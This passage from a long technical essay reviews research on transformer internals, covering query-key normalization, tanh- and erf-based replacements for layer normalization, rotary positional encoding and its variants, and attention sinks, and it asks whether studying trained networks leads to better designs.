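where $d_h$ is the length of the list of numbers in each query or key. Suppose two tokens score 2 and 1.5, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If training makes all the queries and keys four times longer, the scores become 32 and 24, and the weights become 0.9997 and 0.0003. The head now reads from only one token. Its gradient is also close to zero, so it can hardly learn to look elsewhere.

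*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that at about 8 billion parameters, training diverged after a few thousand steps. The researchers traced the failure to extremely large attention scores and nearly one-hot attention weights, and fixed it with QK-Norm, which applies LayerNorm to queries and keys before their dot product. A later study, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate, so researchers no longer needed a huge model to study it. Its evidence suggests that the scores grow because queries and keys get longer, which QK-Norm controls, and not because their directions line up better.

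The technique is older than this diagnosis, though. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed a version of it for translating between languages with little training data, as part of a recipe that raised scores by 0.928 BLEU on average. The diagnosis gave engineers a reason to use an existing technique in large models.

QK-Norm's benefits are what the obstacle view predicts. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao et al., 2026) compares models trained with and without it at five sizes. QK-Norm lowered validation loss by 0.09 at 190 million parameters and 0.02 at 370 million, made no difference at 760 million and 1 billion, and raised loss by 0.01 at 7 billion. Standard attention trained successfully in all these runs, so QK-Norm had no divergence to prevent. For large models, it is mostly useful as a safeguard in case training would otherwise diverge.

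Tao and colleagues also argue that QK-Norm discards useful information in the lengths of queries and keys. A longer query makes a token's attention more selective, and a longer key draws more attention to a token from everywhere. They tested this in their smallest models by shuffling the lengths of keys among tokens without changing the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by almost nothing with QK-Norm, so the standard model had been using the lengths. Their alternative, QK-MAP, passes each token's vector through learned sines and cosines before forming queries and keys. The resulting vector always has the same length, but its direction still depends on the length of the original vector. QK-MAP had the lowest validation loss at every model size, beating QK-Norm by 0.12 at 190 million parameters and 0.04 at 7 billion.

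Ioffe and Szegedy had raised a similar objection in 2015, when they rejected normalizing each example by its own statistics because that discards the absolute scale of its activations. LayerNorm normalizes each example this way, and it became the standard choice in transformers anyway.

QK-Norm doesn't remove every source of growth either. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) adapts the technique to a compressed form of attention, and in its experiments attention scores still rose slowly before levelling off. The learned scales that follow normalization caused this rise. Donaghy and colleagues removed those scales from their model.

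### Dynamic Tanh: from a plot to a new layer

In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by looking at what trained LayerNorms do. They fed a batch of data to each of three models, an image classifier, a speech model and an image generator, and plotted every LayerNorm input against its output before the learned scale and offset were applied. The points lay close to a straight line in early layers, but in many deeper layers they formed an S-shaped curve that looked very much like tanh, which is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1.

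This is odd at first, because LayerNorm only subtracts one number and divides by another. For any single token, the plot has to be a straight line. The curve appears because different tokens have different lines. Take token A with entries (−2, −1, 1, 2) and token B with entries (−20, −1, 1, 20). Both have a mean of zero. Their standard deviations are about 1.58 and 14.16, so B's line is about a ninth as steep as A's. These are the results for the positive entries, and the negative ones mirror them:

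| Token | Entry | After LayerNorm | 1.41 × tanh(0.7 × entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| A | 2 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| B | 20 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The output rises from 0 to 1.26 as the entry goes from 0 to 2, but only to 1.41 as the entry reaches 20. Together, A's short, steep line and the ends of B's long, shallow line make an S. In the real networks, about 99% of points were in the nearly straight middle of the S, and the extreme values came from only a few positions in the vector.

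Zhu and colleagues replaced the whole layer with this curve. Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, is

$$\text{DyT}(x_k)=\gamma_k\tanh(\alpha x_k)+\beta_k ,$$

where the single number $\alpha$ is learned for each layer. DyT treats every activation separately and computes no mean or variance. The table shows what this costs. LayerNorm turns an entry of 1 into 0.63 in token A but 0.07 in token B, because B's other entries are so large. DyT has to give both the same output, since it can't see the rest of the vector.

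Their experiments support the idea that squashing extreme values is the important part. When they removed the tanh from an image classifier and kept only $\alpha$, training diverged. Replacing tanh with a function that cuts values off at −1 and 1 worked almost as well. During training, $\alpha$ closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the activations. So each layer learned an overall scale, whereas LayerNorm computes a separate one for each token.

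They then trained language models with the LLaMA architecture on 200 billion tokens, with RMSNorm or with DyT.

| Model | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT | Best starting α (attention / elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| 13B | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.6 / 0.15 |
| 34B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.2 / 0.05 |
| 70B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.2 / 0.05 |

Average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were identical at every size, which is impressive for a layer that processes each number separately. One reservation is that language models needed a carefully chosen starting value of $\alpha$, and wider networks needed smaller values. Zhu and colleagues chose it using trial runs of 30 billion tokens, each 15% as long as the final run.

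Second, the table reports losses to only two decimal places, so it rules out a large drop in efficiency from DyT but not a modest one. Moving up one model size in the table raises compute by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.6 and lowers the loss by 0.03 to 0.06. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes very roughly 10% to 40% more compute.

DyT's appeal is speed and simplicity, and lowering the loss of language models was never its main aim. Zhu and colleagues found that it cut the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 8%. The saving could be larger when engineers split a model across many chips, because RMSNorm then needs the chips to exchange statistics. *SwiftQK* (2026) describes the same problem for the kind of QK-Norm that normalizes all heads together.

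### Derf: four properties and a search

A theoretical analysis by Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, suggests that tanh isn't the closest imitation of normalization. Leaving out the learned scale and $\epsilon$, RMSNorm is

$$y_k=\sqrt d\;\frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{m\neq k}x_m^2+x_k^2}} .$$

The other activations enter only through the first sum. Replacing that sum with a constant $b$ gives a function of one activation, $\sqrt d\,x_k/\sqrt{b+x_k^2}$. In a simulation with extreme values, this function reproduced RMSNorm's output much more accurately than tanh did. Stollenwerk didn't train any networks with it.

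In December 2025, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, took a more experimental approach. They changed one property of the curve at a time in an image classifier and found that four mattered:

- The curve should be centred on zero. Shifting it up, down or sideways by 2 made training fail.
- It should be bounded. A plain straight line failed, but the same line cut off at −1 and 1 trained well.
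- It should respond to small inputs. A wide enough flat stretch around zero made training diverge.
- It should always rise or always fall. Curves that did both still trained, but lost one or two percentage points of accuracy.

They then collected functions that had all four properties and tested them on an image classifier and two image generators. The error function, erf, an S-curve related to the normal distribution, worked best. The resulting layer, Derf, computes $\gamma_k\,\text{erf}(\alpha x_k+s)+\beta_k$, where $s$ is a learned shift. The classifier was 82.8% accurate with Derf, compared with 82.3% with LayerNorm, and Derf also did better on image generation, speech and DNA.

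One of the candidates has the same shape as Stollenwerk's function, but it only matched LayerNorm on the classifier and did slightly worse on both generators. So the closest imitation of normalization was not the best replacement for it. Zhu and colleagues' plot led researchers to this family of curves, which they narrowed down with experiments before choosing the best one by trial and error. Both understanding and search contributed, although people had set up the search so that it was almost certain to find an S-curve.

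Derf's results on language are weaker. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, it tied with LayerNorm at a validation loss of 2.94, while DyT did slightly worse at 2.97. In every model Chen and colleagues tested, Derf and DyT fitted the training data less well than the normalized version did, so Derf's advantage elsewhere must come from generalizing better to new data. Better generalization helps an image classifier that sees the same pictures hundreds of times, but it should matter less for a language model that sees most of its text only once and has little opportunity to memorize it.

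### Where the replacements fail

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found this dependence on data. In a model with 64 million parameters, DyT's validation loss was 27.3% lower than LayerNorm's with 1 million tokens of training text, but 18.8% higher with 118 million. At 118 million tokens, DyT's loss remained higher in larger models, with the gap reaching 27.9% at 3.78 billion parameters.

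Training processed about 164 million tokens, so it went through the small dataset more than 160 times. The LayerNorm model almost completely memorized it, with a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. DyT made memorizing harder. Verma attributes this to DyT acting as a regularizer, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. On the larger dataset, dropout, a standard regularizer that randomly switches off activations during training, made the LayerNorm model perform about as badly as the DyT model.

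This explanation doesn't fit all the results. For the same input, a larger $\alpha$ pushes more activations onto the flat part of the curve and should limit the model more. But raising the starting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 3 reduced DyT's penalty on the larger dataset from 42% to 15.5%, so some of the penalty may come from a badly set $\alpha$. DyT was also unreliable in LLaMA-style models, where 2 of 6 training runs failed to converge. All three runs in which Verma replaced the SwiGLU feed-forward function converged.

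*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) found a problem that depends on the optimizer. Abouzeid trained models with 1 billion parameters for 1,000 steps with either AdamW, a common form of Adam, or Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out each weight matrix's update across directions. The table shows the average validation loss over three runs, in nats (the unit of $-\ln p$).

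| Layer | AdamW | Gap to RMSNorm | Muon | Gap to RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | | 3.32 | |
| DyT | 4.20 | 0.32 | 3.54 | 0.22 |
| Derf | 4.19 | 0.31 | 4.29 | 0.97 |

Muon helped RMSNorm and DyT a great deal but made Derf worse. No run crashed, and Derf's gap under Muon was only 0.13 at step 100, so a short trial would not have revealed the problem.

Abouzeid then found that the weights had grown more than twice as large under Muon as under AdamW, and so had the activations that reached erf. In the last layer, 83% of erf's outputs were stuck near −1 or 1, compared with 10% under AdamW. Erf flattens sooner than tanh, which helps explain why DyT avoided the problem. Training also couldn't correct the saturation by reducing $\alpha$, because the gradient for $\alpha$ nearly vanishes where the curve is flat.

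Generic remedies such as limiting the size of gradients or shrinking the weights did not help. Starting $\alpha$ at 0.3 instead of 0.5, which keeps more activations on the sloping part of the curve, cut the gap from 0.97 to 0.19, or by about 80%. A second fix cut it by about 84% by tracking the typical size of the activations and rescaling them, which restores some of the normalization that Derf was meant to remove.

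This is a good example of how diagnosis can lead to a simple repair when standard remedies don't provide one. But Abouzeid warns that activations would keep growing in a longer run, so a fixed starting value might fail again. Halving Muon's learning rate also cut the gap, to 0.28 in a single run, so part of the problem may be that the learning rate was too high for Derf. RMSNorm with Muon, which needed no repair, was still the best combination.

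### Can all these results be right?

Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between DyT and RMSNorm, while Verma and Abouzeid found large differences with the same kind of optimizer. The two groups' experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment, all with AdamW | Parameters | Tokens processed | Starting α | DyT's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7B | 200B | Tuned | 0.01 |
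| Zhu and colleagues | 70B | 200B | Tuned | 0.00 |
| Abouzeid | 1B | 1B | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Verma | 64M | 0.16B | 2.0 | 0.68 |

Verma suggests that the amount of training data per parameter explains the difference between the two sets of results, since both critical studies used far less than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that researchers consider efficient. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Zhu and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on only about 3 tokens per parameter and found no gap. Small model size can't fully explain it either, because DyT was only 0.03 behind in Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 model, for which they had tuned $\alpha$.

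That leaves the length of training and the tuning of $\alpha$, and there is some evidence for both. When Verma doubled the number of training steps, DyT's extra loss fell from 0.68 to 0.36. Zhu and colleagues had found that in networks as wide as Abouzeid's, $\alpha$ should start at 1.0 in attention and 0.5 elsewhere for the best results, about twice the values Abouzeid used. The most likely explanation is that DyT learns slowly at first and mostly catches up in a long, well-tuned run. If so, the original parity result and the later failures are both correct, but none of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

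Model developers still use normalization. Tao and colleagues list OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use QK-Norm. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that Google's Gemma 4 also uses QK-Norm and applies RMSNorm both before and after its attention and feed-forward layers. These open models contain more normalization than the 2017 transformer did. Caution may explain part of this, since one expensive failed run could outweigh the benefit of saving 8% of training time.

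A fair test would train models with RMSNorm, DyT and Derf at four or more compute budgets covering at least a hundredfold range, using about 20 tokens per parameter and both AdamW and Muon. Each layer would need equal tuning of its learning rate and, where it has one, its $\alpha$. The researchers would report losses to three decimal places, running times, and the number of failed runs. A smaller version is feasible, since Abouzeid's main experiments took about 250 GPU-hours and running them for 20 times as many tokens would take about 5,000.

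If DyT's compute-equivalent gain over RMSNorm approached 1 as budgets grew, DyT would be a real improvement because it is faster, and that improvement would have begun with a plot of what trained networks do. If the gain stayed far enough below 1 to outweigh the time saved, Zhu and colleagues would still have described trained LayerNorms correctly, but their description wouldn't have produced a better layer.

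## Are positional encodings better designed or learned?

People designed the form of the best positional encodings so far, although training can set some of the numbers in them slightly better than people did. Potts chose positional encoding as the example to show that studying networks can produce lasting improvements, but the history only partly fits that argument. RoPE, the encoding in most current language models, came from a mathematical requirement. Later analysis of trained models mostly showed which parts of RoPE a network could do without.

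### From numbered slots to distances

An attention layer computes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of the items in it. Without extra information about position, a single layer processing the word "it" would give the same output if someone shuffled all the earlier words. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used sines and cosines to mark position. A shift in position acts on these waves as a linear operation, and the paper chose them on the hypothesis that this would help the network use relative positions. It also tested learning a separate vector for each position and got nearly identical results.

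GPT-2 and BERT used a table of learned vectors, one for each position. The table contains almost no assumptions about position, but it has a fixed number of rows, so a model trained with 1,024 rows has no vector for token 1,025.

Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, measured how similar the vectors that training puts in these tables were for different positions, across several families of pretrained models. Similarity tended to fall with distance, as it does for the hand-designed waves. In GPT-2 it also rose and fell periodically, for reasons nobody has explained well. The small models in the Galactica family showed similar oscillations, while the pattern in the 6.7-billion-parameter one was closer to a simple decline. Training had partly reproduced the designed pattern, with quirks that depended on the model and the data.

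Other researchers dropped numbered positions and encoded the distance between two tokens. Shaw and colleagues did this with learned vectors in 2018. Google's T5 model (2019) simplified the idea to one learned number for each offset, added to the attention score:

$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j+b_{j-i}.$$

The tutorial *17.2. Positional Encoding* notes that relative encodings showed promise in areas such as music but did not consistently beat absolute ones. ALiBi (2021) replaced the learned numbers with a fixed penalty that grows in proportion to distance, more steeply in some heads than in others. Its designers had measured how badly earlier encodings handled texts longer than those in training, and chose the slopes by hand after trying several sets.

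| Encoding | What people fixed | What training sets | Where the design came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines, 2017 | The whole vector | Nothing | A mathematical property of waves |
| Learned absolute positions | The maximum length | One vector per position | Trial |
| Shaw and colleagues, T5 | Only distance matters | A vector or number per offset | A requirement about distance |
| ALiBi, 2021 | A straight-line penalty | Nothing | Failures on long texts, then trial |
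| RoPE, 2021 | Rotation speeds | Nothing | A requirement about distance |

None of these designs is known to have started from measurements inside a trained network. ALiBi comes closest, but its designers measured how well models predicted text, not what happened inside them.

### How rotation encodes distance

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers. It treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take one pair that turns by $\theta$ radians per token, and write $R(a)$ for a rotation by angle $a$. The query at position $i$ becomes $R(i\theta)q$ and the key at position $j$ becomes $R(j\theta)k$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, and successive rotations add up, so the dot product is

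$$\big(R(i\theta)q\big)^{\top}R(j\theta)k=q^{\top}R(-i\theta)R(j\theta)k=q^{\top}R\big((j-i)\theta\big)k .$$

Only the offset $j-i$ remains. EleutherAI, an open research group, explains this geometrically. Moving both tokens by the same amount turns both arrows by the same angle, so the angle between them stays the same, and so does their dot product. If $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ are the arrows' angles before rotation, the result is

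$$\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\big((j-i)\theta+\phi_k-\phi_q\big),$$

and the attention score adds up these terms over all pairs.

Each pair has its own speed. With $d$ numbers per head and a base $b$, the speeds are

$$\theta_m=b^{-2m/d},\qquad m=0,1,\dots,\tfrac d2-1 .$$

In a head of 64 numbers with the usual base of 10,000, the fastest of the 32 pairs turns by one radian per token, so it completes a full turn in $2\pi\approx6.3$ tokens. The slowest turns by $10{,}000^{-62/64}\approx0.000133$ radians per token and takes about 47,000 tokens.

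| Pair | Tokens per turn | Rotation over 1 token | Over 100 tokens | Over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 6.3 | 57° | 16 turns | 1,592 turns |
| m = 8 | 63 | 5.7° | 1.6 turns | 159 turns |
| m = 16 | 628 | 0.57° | 57° | 16 turns |
| m = 24 | 6,283 | 0.06° | 5.7° | 1.6 turns |
| m = 31 | 47,117 | 0.008° | 0.8° | 76° |

The fast pairs can be used to distinguish neighbouring tokens. The slow ones hardly change over ordinary distances, and in a text of 2,048 tokens the slowest 11 don't complete a single turn.

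RoPE's inventors kept the base from the 2017 Transformer's sinusoidal encoding. They argued that the resulting rotation speeds make attention fade with distance, which seemed sensible for language.

### What a trained model did with the slow pairs

In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) disputed that explanation. Scores fade with distance if the query and key start out aligned, but if they start out misaligned, rotation can align them, and the score then grows with distance. For any distance, some query and key pair matches best at exactly that distance. So RoPE, like batch normalization, worked well even though its original justification was doubtful.

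They then examined Gemma 7B, an open Google model. The lengths of the query and key arrows in a pair limit how much that pair can add to the score, so they averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs had much longer arrows in every layer. RoPE doesn't rotate value vectors, and these showed no such pattern, which suggests that the network was adapting to the rotation.

A few heads, mostly in the first and last layers, relied on the fast pairs instead. One attended almost entirely to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without positional encoding can't do this, because it can't distinguish two copies of the same token.

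They concluded that fast pairs mainly carry position and slow pairs mainly carry meaning. The division isn't strict. One head attended to an apostrophe only when it was the previous token, which required both content and position information.

Slow pairs also carry meaning imperfectly, because they still rotate a little. In the example above, two tokens 10,000 positions apart differ by 76° in the slowest pair, so a perfect match there adds only $\cos 76°\approx0.24$ of what it would add for neighbours. Llama 3's developers raised the base to 500,000. In the same example, a full turn of the slowest pair would then take about 2 million tokens. Barbero and colleagues suspect this is why a larger base helps with long texts.

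Their own proposal, p-RoPE, stops the slow pairs from rotating. It keeps the fastest fraction $p$ of the rotations, so $p=1$ is ordinary RoPE and $p=0$ is no positional encoding. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. The table shows perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better.

| Encoding | Wikipedia text | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
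| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest quarter not rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |

The best version lowered the loss on Wikipedia by about 0.005 nats and hardly changed it on FlanV2. Freezing the fastest quarter also beat RoPE slightly on Wikipedia, which the theory doesn't predict. These results are decent evidence that the slowest rotations are unnecessary, but weak evidence that removing them helps. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*. When they switched off the rotation in pairs below a band with unusually long arrows in several trained models, performance barely changed.

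### Gemma 4 uses the idea to save memory

Barbero did this research at Google DeepMind, which later adopted p-RoPE for its Gemma 4 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the layers that attend to the whole text use p-RoPE with $p=0.25$, while the more numerous local layers use ordinary RoPE. An outside commentary, *Gemma 4* (2026), explains the choice as Barbero would, as a way to avoid adding noise to meaning over long distances, but Google's report gives memory as the reason.

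While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For long texts, this KV cache can take up more memory than anything else, so most Gemma 4 models reuse keys as values in the global layers. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) shows that reusing keys as values can halve the cache, but rotation interferes with this sharing because it changes the keys and not the values.

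Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, calculates the cache saving for the largest model, which has 31 billion parameters. Each global head has 512 numbers in its key and 512 in its value, or 1,024 in total. With $p=0.25$, only 128 of the key's numbers rotate. The other 384 equal the value's numbers multiplied by fixed weights, so the cache needs only the 512 value numbers and the 128 rotated ones. That is 640 numbers, a saving of 37.5%. In general, this layout saves $(1-p)/2$ of the cache, so the $p=0.75$ that Barbero and colleagues found best would save only 12.5%. The larger saving probably explains why Google chose $p=0.25$, even though it had made the smaller models worse.

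The harm may also be smaller in Gemma 4, because its local layers keep ordinary RoPE and its global layers use a base of one million. With $p=0.25$, the slowest pair that still rotates completes a turn in about 190 tokens at that base, compared with about 60 at a base of 10,000. Google's report doesn't compare Gemma 4 with and without p-RoPE, and Raschka points out that the public release includes no ablation showing how much any one change contributed to the model's gains.

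Bainsla found that the open serving programs he checked still stored all 1,024 numbers. His prototype used the saving, which cut the total cache per request by a factor of 1.34 to 1.40 for texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

So an insight from studying a trained model did make it into a widely used model, but its stated benefit there is lower memory use, not better predictions. Trial and error might have led to the same design. According to NovelAI's *Why random rotations are good for RoPE*, engineers once rotated only part of each head because RoPE was slow to compute. The analysis of the trained model added a reason to choose the slowly rotating pairs as the ones to leave unrotated.

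### Letting training set the speeds

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, started from the same finding and took the decision away from the designer. LeRoPE multiplies each rotation speed by a learned factor,

$$\hat\theta_m=e^{\alpha_m}\theta_m ,$$

with every $\alpha_m$ starting at zero, so training begins with ordinary RoPE. All layers and heads share the factors. With heads of 64 numbers, this adds 32 parameters to the whole model.

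They trained models at five sizes from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter and texts of 2,048 tokens. LeRoPE had a lower loss than RoPE at every size. RoPE needed about 7% more compute to match it at the smallest size and 3.4% more at the largest. Most of this drop in compute-equivalent gain came between the smaller sizes, and the gain was almost the same at the two largest. The 4.1-fold yearly growth in training budgets mentioned earlier would make up the 3.4% difference in about nine days.

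The comparisons at 217 million parameters show where this gain comes from.

| Change to RoPE with base 10,000 | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | +0.0173 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | −0.0006 |
| LeRoPE's final speeds, fixed from the start | −0.0036 |
| Base of 500,000 | −0.0039 |
| Speeds learned separately for each layer and head | −0.0039 |
| LeRoPE | −0.0057 |

By Karypis and colleagues' figures, p-RoPE achieved 10.4% of LeRoPE's gain. Even this small gain may be due to chance, since differences below about 0.002 are within the variation between runs, but p-RoPE also did slightly better than RoPE at each of the three larger sizes.

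The learned speeds support the analysis behind p-RoPE. Training left the fast pairs close to their original speeds and slowed the slow pairs almost to zero. This happened in every run, at every size, and in models trained on computer code. At this text length, the slowdown began about halfway through the 32 pairs, so the learned speeds resembled p-RoPE with $p\approx0.5$.

But in LeRoPE, one pair also came to dominate the positional part of the score, with a turn about 2.2 times as long as the training texts, and no value of $p$ can express this pattern. Removing that pair from a trained model raised the loss by 0.762 nats, while removing any other raised it by at most 0.069. So analysis identified which settings were worth learning, and training then found better values for them than the analysts had proposed.

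Only part of LeRoPE's advantage required learning. Raising RoPE's base by hand did about as well as using LeRoPE's final speeds from the start. The rest of the advantage came from learning the speeds together with the other weights. Over three runs each, LeRoPE beat RoPE by 0.0066 nats with the standard base but by only 0.0027 with the larger one, so its compute-equivalent gain over a well-chosen base is probably less than half the headline figure.

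### Stretching RoPE to longer texts

Training on very long texts takes a lot of compute, so developers often train on shorter ones and then extend the model to longer ones. RoPE can compute an angle for any distance, but in a longer text a slow pair will reach angles that never occurred in training. In the example above, the pair with $m=24$ turns by up to 2.05 radians in a text of 2,048 tokens and by up to 4.1 radians in one twice as long.

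The usual remedy is to slow the rotations down. If the new text is $s$ times as long, each speed is multiplied by one of these factors:

$$\gamma^{\text{PI}}_m=\frac1s,\qquad \gamma^{\text{NTK}}_m=\Big(\frac1s\Big)^{2m/(d-2)},\qquad \gamma^{\text{YaRN}}_m=\kappa_m+\frac{1-\kappa_m}{s}.$$

Positional interpolation (PI) slows every pair equally, including the fast pairs that distinguish neighbours, so neighbours become harder to tell apart. NTK scaling, which a pseudonymous user posted on Reddit in June 2023, leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the others by a factor that increases from the faster pairs to the slower ones. YaRN does something similar with a weight $\kappa_m$ that runs from 1 for fast pairs to 0 for slow ones, and also adjusts the softmax's sharpness.

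Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, used Barbero's account to explain what goes wrong with these methods. The methods all slow the pairs that carry meaning, so a head that matches content over long distances gets different angles from those its weights were trained with. Without further training, a model with YaRN maintained its perplexity on texts up to twice the training length, but it couldn't retrieve facts from far back. It performed much like a model given only the most recent part of the text. Developers usually train a model on some long texts after rescaling, but this comparison left out that step.

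Learned speeds don't solve the problem either. Without rescaling, LeRoPE deteriorated faster than RoPE on longer texts. Its dominant pair lowers attention scores within the training length but starts raising them just past it. Training didn't penalize this, since the loss depends only on distances that occur in the training texts. With YaRN added, LeRoPE again did better than RoPE and p-RoPE.

### Removing the encoding after training

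A transformer can also work with no positional encoding, an arrangement known as NoPE. It can get position from the rule that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, and only the first token's value contains a certain marker. The head's output then contains the marker at strength 1 for the first token, 1/2 for the second and 1/10 for the tenth, so later layers can use the marker's strength to determine each token's position.

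NoPE models can therefore represent position, but they learn to do so more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues found that a NoPE model with half a billion parameters stayed behind a RoPE model throughout training on 16 billion tokens. Their analysis attributes this to the start of training, when embeddings are small and similar. Attention is then nearly uniform, and the gradients that would make it favour particular positions are tiny. If every token is the same, those gradients are exactly zero. From the first training step, RoPE makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, and the researchers measured much larger gradients with RoPE towards useful patterns such as attending to the previous token.

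This suggests that the encoding is needed mainly while the network learns. Their method, DroPE, trains with RoPE, removes it, and trains a little longer so the model can adjust. After 14 billion tokens with RoPE and 2 billion without, the model matched the perplexity of one that had used RoPE for all 16 billion. They then tested retrieval from texts twice the training length, without training on long texts.

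| Method | Several facts requested (%) | One fact among similar ones (%) | Several values for one key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged or with PI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE with NTK scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on every task, though it still failed more often than it succeeded. It also worked on existing models. After 20 billion tokens of further training with DroPE, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 with the best rescaling method.

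These results fit the view that understanding neural networks helps remove obstacles to their learning. RoPE helps the network get past a slow start, and the benefit for ordinary texts remains after RoPE is removed. NoPE might catch up with enough training, but 16 billion tokens were not enough to show it.

### Did RoPE do without human priors?

Potts saw no human priors in the move to better positional encodings, but RoPE contains at least two. It makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, not on where they are in the text, and it spreads the rotation speeds over a fixed range that people chose. The first is a symmetry, and Sutton specifically warned against building in symmetries. But it is a mild one, much like the convolutions he accepts in vision networks, and it suits music and DNA as well as language.

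Luo and Love interpret the same history in the opposite way from Potts. They see learned position tables as following the bitter lesson, and the return to a fixed scheme as showing one of its limits. They are right that RoPE brought back a human prior, but they take that prior to be the assumption that distant words matter less, and Barbero and colleagues showed that RoPE allows attention to fade with distance without requiring it.

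Potts's account fits the later work better. The studies behind p-RoPE, LeRoPE and DroPE examined how trained networks use position or how they learn it, and each relaxed a constraint designers had imposed. This kind of understanding is compatible with the bitter lesson because researchers can use it to identify which assumptions they can leave to training.

But sometimes more structure helps. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoPE, an encoding that removes the term $\phi_k-\phi_q$ from RoPE's formula. That term lets a token's content shift the distance at which it matches best. On a task that asks for the character a given number of places from another, PoPE raised accuracy from 11% to 95%. In language models, its advantage over RoPE grew from 0.010 nats at 124 million parameters to 0.026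 at 774 million. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found the problem with RoPE through algebra, without first studying a trained model.

None of these studies directly tests Potts's claim that scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough, but there is good reason to believe it. LeRoPE learns 32 numbers, and every pair of tokens in the training data helps set them. The smallest GPT-2 learned a table of about 786,000 numbers, and only texts that reach a position help set its row. Longer inputs would add more rows, and the fewest texts would reach the last ones.

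## Did oddities in trained attention lead to better attention?

Odd patterns in trained attention did lead to new designs, and large open models released in 2025 and 2026 use some of these designs. In most transformers, many heads put much of their attention on a token that carries almost no useful information, usually the first one in the text. This happens in models that train well, unlike the attention collapse that QK-Norm prevents. Researchers traced it to the softmax, which forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, and gave heads other ways to do nothing. But the design with the best-documented gain, a gate on each head's output, came from a broad comparison of gates, and much of its benefit doesn't depend on removing the odd pattern.

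### Why a head can't attend to nothing

Softmax weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head copies information from people's names, and the text so far has ten tokens and no name. If all ten score 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream.

Training can get around this by giving the first token a high score in every text and a value vector close to zero. The table shows the weights when the first token scores 6 and a name, if present, scores 9.

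| Situation | First token | Name | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name, every token scores 0 | 0.10 | | 0.90 |
| No name, first token scores 6 | 0.978 | | 0.022 |
| One name, first token scores 6 | 0.047 | 0.952 | 0.001 |

In the second row, the irrelevant tokens contribute about a fortieth as much as in the first. The head is practically switched off, but it still works when a name appears.

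### What researchers saw

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) came across this pattern while trying to run chatbots on endless text. To save memory, they stored keys and values for only the most recent tokens. With the last 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on a book was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

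They called such tokens attention sinks. Deleting a sink removes most of the softmax's denominator, which makes the other weights far too large. In the example above, the nine irrelevant tokens would go from sharing 2% of the attention to sharing all of it. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it.

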